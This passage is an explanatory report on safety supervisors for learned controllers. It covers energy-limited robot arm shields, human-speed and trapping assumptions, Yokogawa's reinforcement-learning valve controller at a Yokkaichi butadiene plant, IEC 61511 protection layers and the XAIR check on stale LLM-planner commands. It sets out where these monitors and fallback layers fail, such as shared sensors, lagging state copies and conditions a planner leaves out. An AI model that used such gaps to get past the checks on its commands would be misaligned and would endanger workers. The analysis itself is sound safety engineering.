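*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows more speed by limiting the arm's kinetic energy at contact. The limit depends on the body part, the shape that hits it and whether the person can move away, because a hand that can recoil absorbs a blow better than one trapped against a table. The last column below shows the highest speed each limit allows, calculated from the kinetic energy formula, E = ½mv², assuming the arm hits like a 4-kilogram mass.

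| Contact | Energy limit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Blunt surface against a face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge against a hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.43 m/s |
| Edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

Thumm and colleagues criticise the standard's simpler option, which treats contact as safe below 0.25 m/s. At that speed, a 4-kilogram mass has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, which is slightly above the limit for the face and six times the limit for an edge hitting a trapped hand.

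SARA shield uses the same cycle of a short step and a verified stop. If the arm could touch a person, the shield checks whether it could also trap them. It rules out trapping against a surface if, for instance, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface. If two hands could be caught together, it treats them as one thicker body part. It then rejects the motion if the arm's energy exceeds the limit for that kind of contact.

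The limits are less certain than the calculation. Those for blunt contact come from the standard, while those for sharp contact come from studies of skin injury, some of which used animal dewclaws instead of human skin. As a result, the limit for hitting a free hand is 2 joules for a wedge but only 0.49 joules for a blunt surface, presumably because the wedge limit is based on wounds and the blunt limit on pain.

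Thumm and colleagues tested the shield on a real robot arm. In the first test, the arm pressed against a certified force sensor that imitated five body parts, with four tool shapes and five measurements of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In the second test, the arm struck a pendulum, and the height of the pendulum's swing showed how much energy the arm had transferred. That energy also stayed below the limit in every case.

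These tests support the energy calculation, but they do not test the tracking system, because the researchers entered the position of the "person" by hand. They also cover mainly the first impact. A separate force sensor stopped the arm within about 100 milliseconds to limit the squeezing that follows.

### How much work the robot gets done

To measure how much each safety method slows the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, solving a puzzle, driving screws and doing other bench work within the arm's reach. They then simulated how much of a fixed pick-and-place motion the arm would complete under each method. The last column shows how long the arm would need, with a blunt tool, for a job that takes an unsupervised arm one minute.

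| Method | Share of motion completed | Time for a one-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 15 minutes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 2.6 minutes |
| Verified stop, no contact with a moving arm | 59.2% | 1.7 minutes |
| Energy limits, assuming any contact could trap | 82.3% | 1.2 minutes |
| Energy limits, checking whether trapping is possible | 92.6% | 1.1 minutes |

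The fixed zone in the first row performed so poorly partly because people were working inside it nearly all the time. In a cell that workers enter once an hour, the same zone would reduce the robot's completed motion by almost nothing. But at a shared bench, the robot completed nearly nine times as much of its motion with the verified stop as with the fixed zone, and the verified stop still prevented contact with a moving arm. Results for the verified stop varied widely between trials, so a factory would struggle to plan around the average.

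The people in the recordings were beside a stationary robot and might have behaved differently beside a moving one. But in a smaller test with a real moving arm, the arm completed 55.9% of the motion with the verified stop and 93.7% with the energy-limited shield, close to the simulated figures.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements required for contact limits to raise engineering costs, even for simple applications. They think keeping a distance between robot and worker will often remain the better choice where the robot has to move fast.

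### Where the person is, and how fast they can move

The shield protects only people it can locate. Thumm and colleagues assume that measurements of the body's position have a known maximum error and a known maximum delay. They used a motion-capture system in the laboratory and suggest that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it. However, a horizontal scanner covers only a slice of the room, and the robot arm or a crate may block a camera's view of a hand.

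A supervisor could treat every place its sensors cannot cover as possibly occupied by a person, but the robot would then stop more often. Thumm and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2023 navigation tests by giving the shield the exact position of every obstacle. A factory cannot do that, so its robots would probably perform worse than robots tested with near-perfect tracking.

The assumed speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* lists speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for hands and arms, with 1.6 m/s permitted for hands only if the safeguard is at least half a metre away. The 2022 shield used 2 m/s for the whole body. The later shield with energy limits uses 1.6 m/s even for hands, although it lets the robot arm work much closer than half a metre to people.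 During a 0.3-second stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 12 centimetres further than the later shield allows for.

BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) does not cover running, jumping or falling. If someone ran at 4 m/s towards the arm in the worked example from 1.09 metres away, they would reach it after about 0.22 seconds, while it was still moving at about 0.6 m/s. A worker who trips may well also reach the arm before it stops.

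The energy limits also assume that the person does not move into a harmful contact. If an arm moving at 0.4 m/s meets a hand coming the other way at 1.6 m/s, they close at 2 m/s. For the same effective mass, the impact has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still.

### When a stationary robot is dangerous

The argument assumes that a stopped arm is harmless, but an arm that stops with someone's hand pinned to the table may not be, because a motor that holds its position also keeps up the pressure. Separation monitoring should prevent this by stopping the arm before anyone reaches it. Where contact is allowed, or the tracking has failed, the robot needs a second fallback, such as backing away or going limp. However, backing away could trap someone on the other side, and a limp arm may fall.

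The load a robot carries can also injure workers. If a gripper loses power or air pressure, a stationary arm can drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and no limit on the arm's speed prevents that. ISO compares a small hot bolt, which is a harmful load, with a large box of tissues, which is harmless. A supervisor that monitors only the arm's position cannot distinguish them, so the engineer has to provide for the load separately, for example with a gripper that stays closed when the power fails.

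In one navigation benchmark task, stopping the robot could not prevent every violation. The robot had to touch the correct button, and a button could change from correct to incorrect while the robot was on it. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff therefore left the button rule out of the shield.

Humanoid robots, which companies are starting to try in factories, make the problem much harder. A humanoid cannot lock its joints in mid-stride, because it may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its gait and on the software that keeps it balanced. Engineers therefore cannot put a certified stopping time into the separation formula and have to use the longest one they have measured. The robot can also walk towards the person, which adds to the closing speed. If the balancing software is learned, the fallback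 depends on the same kind of controller the supervisor was meant to make safe.

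## Chemical plants and factory commands: checking before the equipment moves

Chemical plants had independent shutdown systems long before they had learned controllers. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, used reinforcement learning to control part of a working plant. The company relied on the plant's existing protection and has not described any new supervisor built for the purpose.

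### Two valves on a butadiene column

The plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, when ENEOS Materials took over. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. It is heated with waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, and steam makes up any shortfall. The column's needs change with the weather and the composition of the feed, so operators kept adjusting two waste-heat valves by hand. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), reports that earlier attempts to automate this with model predictive control and fixed rules had failed.

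The learned controller set both valves itself. It had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the product good enough to ship. It also had to keep the liquid in the column near a target level, because swings in the level can spoil the product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the controller keeps the level within 5% of the target and that they would like to reach 2%. These figures describe an operating range, not a safety limit. Neither company has published the purity requirement or the level at which the column becomes dangerous.

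The controller learned on a simulator based on the plant's design data, in only 30 to 40 learning cycles according to Chai. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers then examined how the controller would have acted on past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Next, they ran it on live data, and veteran operators judged its instructions and entered its valve settings by hand. The controller commanded the valves directly only after these checks, for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the product met its standards throughout and that operators basically only had to watch. The operators were nervous at first, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

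Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of use, and that it had cut steam consumption by 40% compared with manual control. The baseline is the steam previously needed to hold the liquid level, and the announcement gives no absolute quantities. Neither company describes a trial that alternated between manual and learned control, so differences in weather or feed may account for part of the saving.

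The accounts also disagree about whether the controller changed. According to the 2023 announcement, it stayed in use, unmodified, after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But in the article that quotes the plant staff, Yokogawa reports that a new version started running in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Chai lists zero model changes but writes that the model "learned new process dynamics" after a modification in the second year. If engineers retrained the controller, they needed to repeat the checks, and if it learned while running, the original checks covered only an earlier version.

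Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several coordinated learned controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a solvent called amine strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the learned controller now runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary control loops.

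### The layers a plant already has

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, treats protection as a series of layers. The table shows how these layers might apply to pressure in a distillation column. The figures are illustrative percentages of the column's pressure limit.

| Layer | What it does | Acts at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Adjusts valves to hold the pressure near its target | 70% |
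| Alarm and operator | Warns a person, who cuts the heat by hand | 80% |
| Independent shutdown system | Cuts the heat automatically | 90% |
| Relief valve | Vents the column | 100% |

The shutdown system acts when a measurement crosses a fixed trip point, whatever the cause. Unlike the supervisors in earlier sections, it does not check the controller's proposed actions.

A learned controller replaces part of the first layer, the ordinary control system, and leaves the other layers in place. The standard already requires engineers to assume that this system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless they build it to the safety standard too. A plant that can survive a failure of its ordinary controller should therefore survive a bad command from a learned one.

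That argument is good, but it depends on how often the controller fails. If ordinary control requires the shutdown system once in 11 years, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. If a learned controller requires it once a year, both fail together once in 100 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. Chai reports three years of full operation at Yokkaichi, but neither company has said how many alarms or shutdowns occurred in that time. Even if there were none, the true rate could be as high as one a year, since a plant with that rate has a 5% chance of going three years without one.

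The trip point must also leave enough time to act. In the example above, suppose the shutdown system takes 30 seconds to cut the heat. With one heat valve stuck fully open, pressure rises by 12 percentage points a minute and peaks at 96%. With two fully open, it rises by 24 points a minute and reaches 102%, so the relief valve opens. Plant staff at Yokkaichi say that a person cannot operate two valves at once but the learned controller can. Engineers who chose the trip point by considering one faulty valve at a time would therefore have to reconsider it. If they assumed the worst position of every valve, the protection already covers any controller, learned or not.

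### When the layers fail together

If the learned controller and the shutdown system read the same pressure sensor and that sensor sticks at 70%, the controller may keep adding heat and the shutdown system will never trip. Plants usually give the shutdown system its own sensors for this reason. Separate sensors can still fail together if nobody maintains them properly. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery after operators overfilled a distillation column. As they overfilled it, the column's level gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

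Yokogawa states that existing interlocks and other safety functions protected the JSR column, and plant staff mention its safety instrumentation. Neither company has said which sensors the learned controller shares with the shutdown system. Yokogawa defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, which would not restrain a controller on a column already running.

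A shutdown is a poor fallback to use often. The plant loses production, and restarting it can be dangerous, as when the Texas City column overfilled during a startup. Butadiene left too long in a disused length of pipe can also form a solid polymer that grows until the pipe bursts, as happened before a 2019 explosion in Port Neches, Texas.

The Yokkaichi staff have a gentler option. They say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", meaning the plant's ordinary control system. But in normal operation, experienced people adjusted these two valves by hand, and ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of such people as one reason for its interest in AI. As the learned controller continues to work well, fewer operators will have recent practice at adjusting the valves themselves.

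In Europe, the strength of these layers may also determine a plant's legal duties. Le Fil IA reports that under the EU's AI Act, a system used only to optimise or automate a process is not a safety component unless its failure endangers health or safety. Whether a learned controller that moves valves falls under the stricter rules would depend on each site's risk analysis.

### Commands that go out of date

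At Yokkaichi, the column could have changed between the time the controller proposed settings and the time operators typed them in. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters on a column that changes slowly, but it can matter a great deal on an assembly line.

Suppose a planner built on a language model decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second to respond, and the command then waits for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command was safe when the planner issued it and may have been safe when the person approved it, but now it could start the conveyor while someone's hands are inside. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) call this the execution gap in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*.

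Their remedy is to make each command carry the assumptions behind it. Along with the action, its target and its priority, the command states:

- when the planner made the decision
- how old the decision may be at the first check, and how old at release
- which conditions must hold, such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open"

Software called XAIR checks the command on arrival, at time t_v, and again just before release, at time t_g. If t_d is the time of the decision and d the deadline, the second check requires

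t_g − t_d ≤ d, every condition true at t_g, and n(t_g) = n(t_v)

Here n is a version number that goes up whenever a value the command depends on changes. The number matters when an operator pauses the line and then resumes it. All the conditions are true again, but a command issued before the pause may no longer be wanted.

XAIR can check only the conditions it receives. When D'Agati and colleagues left out the condition about the line, XAIR released the restart after every pause. A factory can prevent this by giving each type of action a set of conditions that the planner cannot remove.

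### Where the last check has to happen

A second check narrows the gap but does not close it, because XAIR works from a copy of the plant's state that lags behind the original in the machine's own controller. D'Agati and colleagues therefore send the version number to the controller with the command. The controller runs its program every 10 milliseconds and executes the command only if its own version number still matches in the cycle that starts the action.

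They compared this with sending the command unconditionally after XAIR's check, and with an ordinary interlock that rechecks the conditions in the controller but ignores version numbers. In each trial, an operator's pause reached the controller within 200 milliseconds of the command being submitted. In some trials, the operator resumed the line soon afterwards.

| Last check | Commands that ran on a paused line | Commands that ran after a pause and resumption |
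|---|---|---|
| XAIR's copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Conditions, in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number, in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The useful finding is the width of the gap, with at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission escaping XAIR's check. The first row does not mean that half of all commands would go wrong in a factory, because the researchers chose when the pauses came. As D'Agati and colleagues say, the zeros follow from the design.

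The version number can also block commands that are still valid. If unrelated changes raise it λ times a second at regular intervals, and Δ seconds pass between the two checks, the chance of a false refusal is about λΔ. For a delay of 6.4 milliseconds, the predicted rate is 13% at 20 changes a second and 64% at 100. The measured rates for a version number covering the whole plant were 12% and 64%. Three fast-changing variables inside the controller had a similar effect when one version number covered everything it held: between 37% and 100% of valid commands never ran, depending on how fast the variables changed. The controller refused none of 800 valid commands when the number covered only the state of the line.

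A pause within a few milliseconds of a command is rare, so the check is most useful for commands that wait before being carried out. In one factory's production log, the situation changed within a minute for fewer than 1% of decisions, except when the planner decided at the moment a machine became free. Within an hour, it changed for 5% to 43% of decisions, depending on how the factory scheduled its work.

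All the controllers in these tests were software, with no physical machine attached. The guarantee also covers only what the controller tracks. If a restart depends on a production order held in another computer, the controller has only a copy of that order, and the guarantee does not cover changes to the original.

### Refusing a command or correcting a signal

The cruise governor recalculates every half second, so its approval of an action never has to last longer than that. It can also replace a proposed acceleration with a slightly lower one. A command to restart a conveyor usually has no milder version, so XAIR either releases it or withholds it. (The design allows a reduced speed for some commands, but D'Agati and colleagues did not test that.)

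It is reasonable to withhold a command that would start a machine, but withholding a stop would be dangerous. XAIR therefore releases every properly formed stop without checking its conditions, and cancels earlier commands to the same machine. In tests where a stop arrived around the time a restart was waiting for its last check, 238 of 330 restarts went ahead after the stop when XAIR did not cancel them, and none went ahead when it did. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and use a separate safety-rated path.

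XAIR needs no equations of motion and no safe set, so it is easy to add to an existing factory. But without them, it cannot detect that a restart will injure someone if all the stated conditions are true. A continuous supervisor can predict where a machine will move, but it will detect an operator's pause only if the pause is among its limits and it checks again at the moment of release. D'Agati and colleagues expect factories to use both kinds of check. XAIR would determine whether an arm may start its next task, and separation monitoring would control how fast the arm moves near a worker.

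The valves at Yokkaichi are better suited to continuous correction, because a valve can open slightly less than the controller proposed. A supervisor that limited each setting before the valve moved could reduce how often the plant needs its shutdown system. Neither company has said whether the learned controller has such limits.
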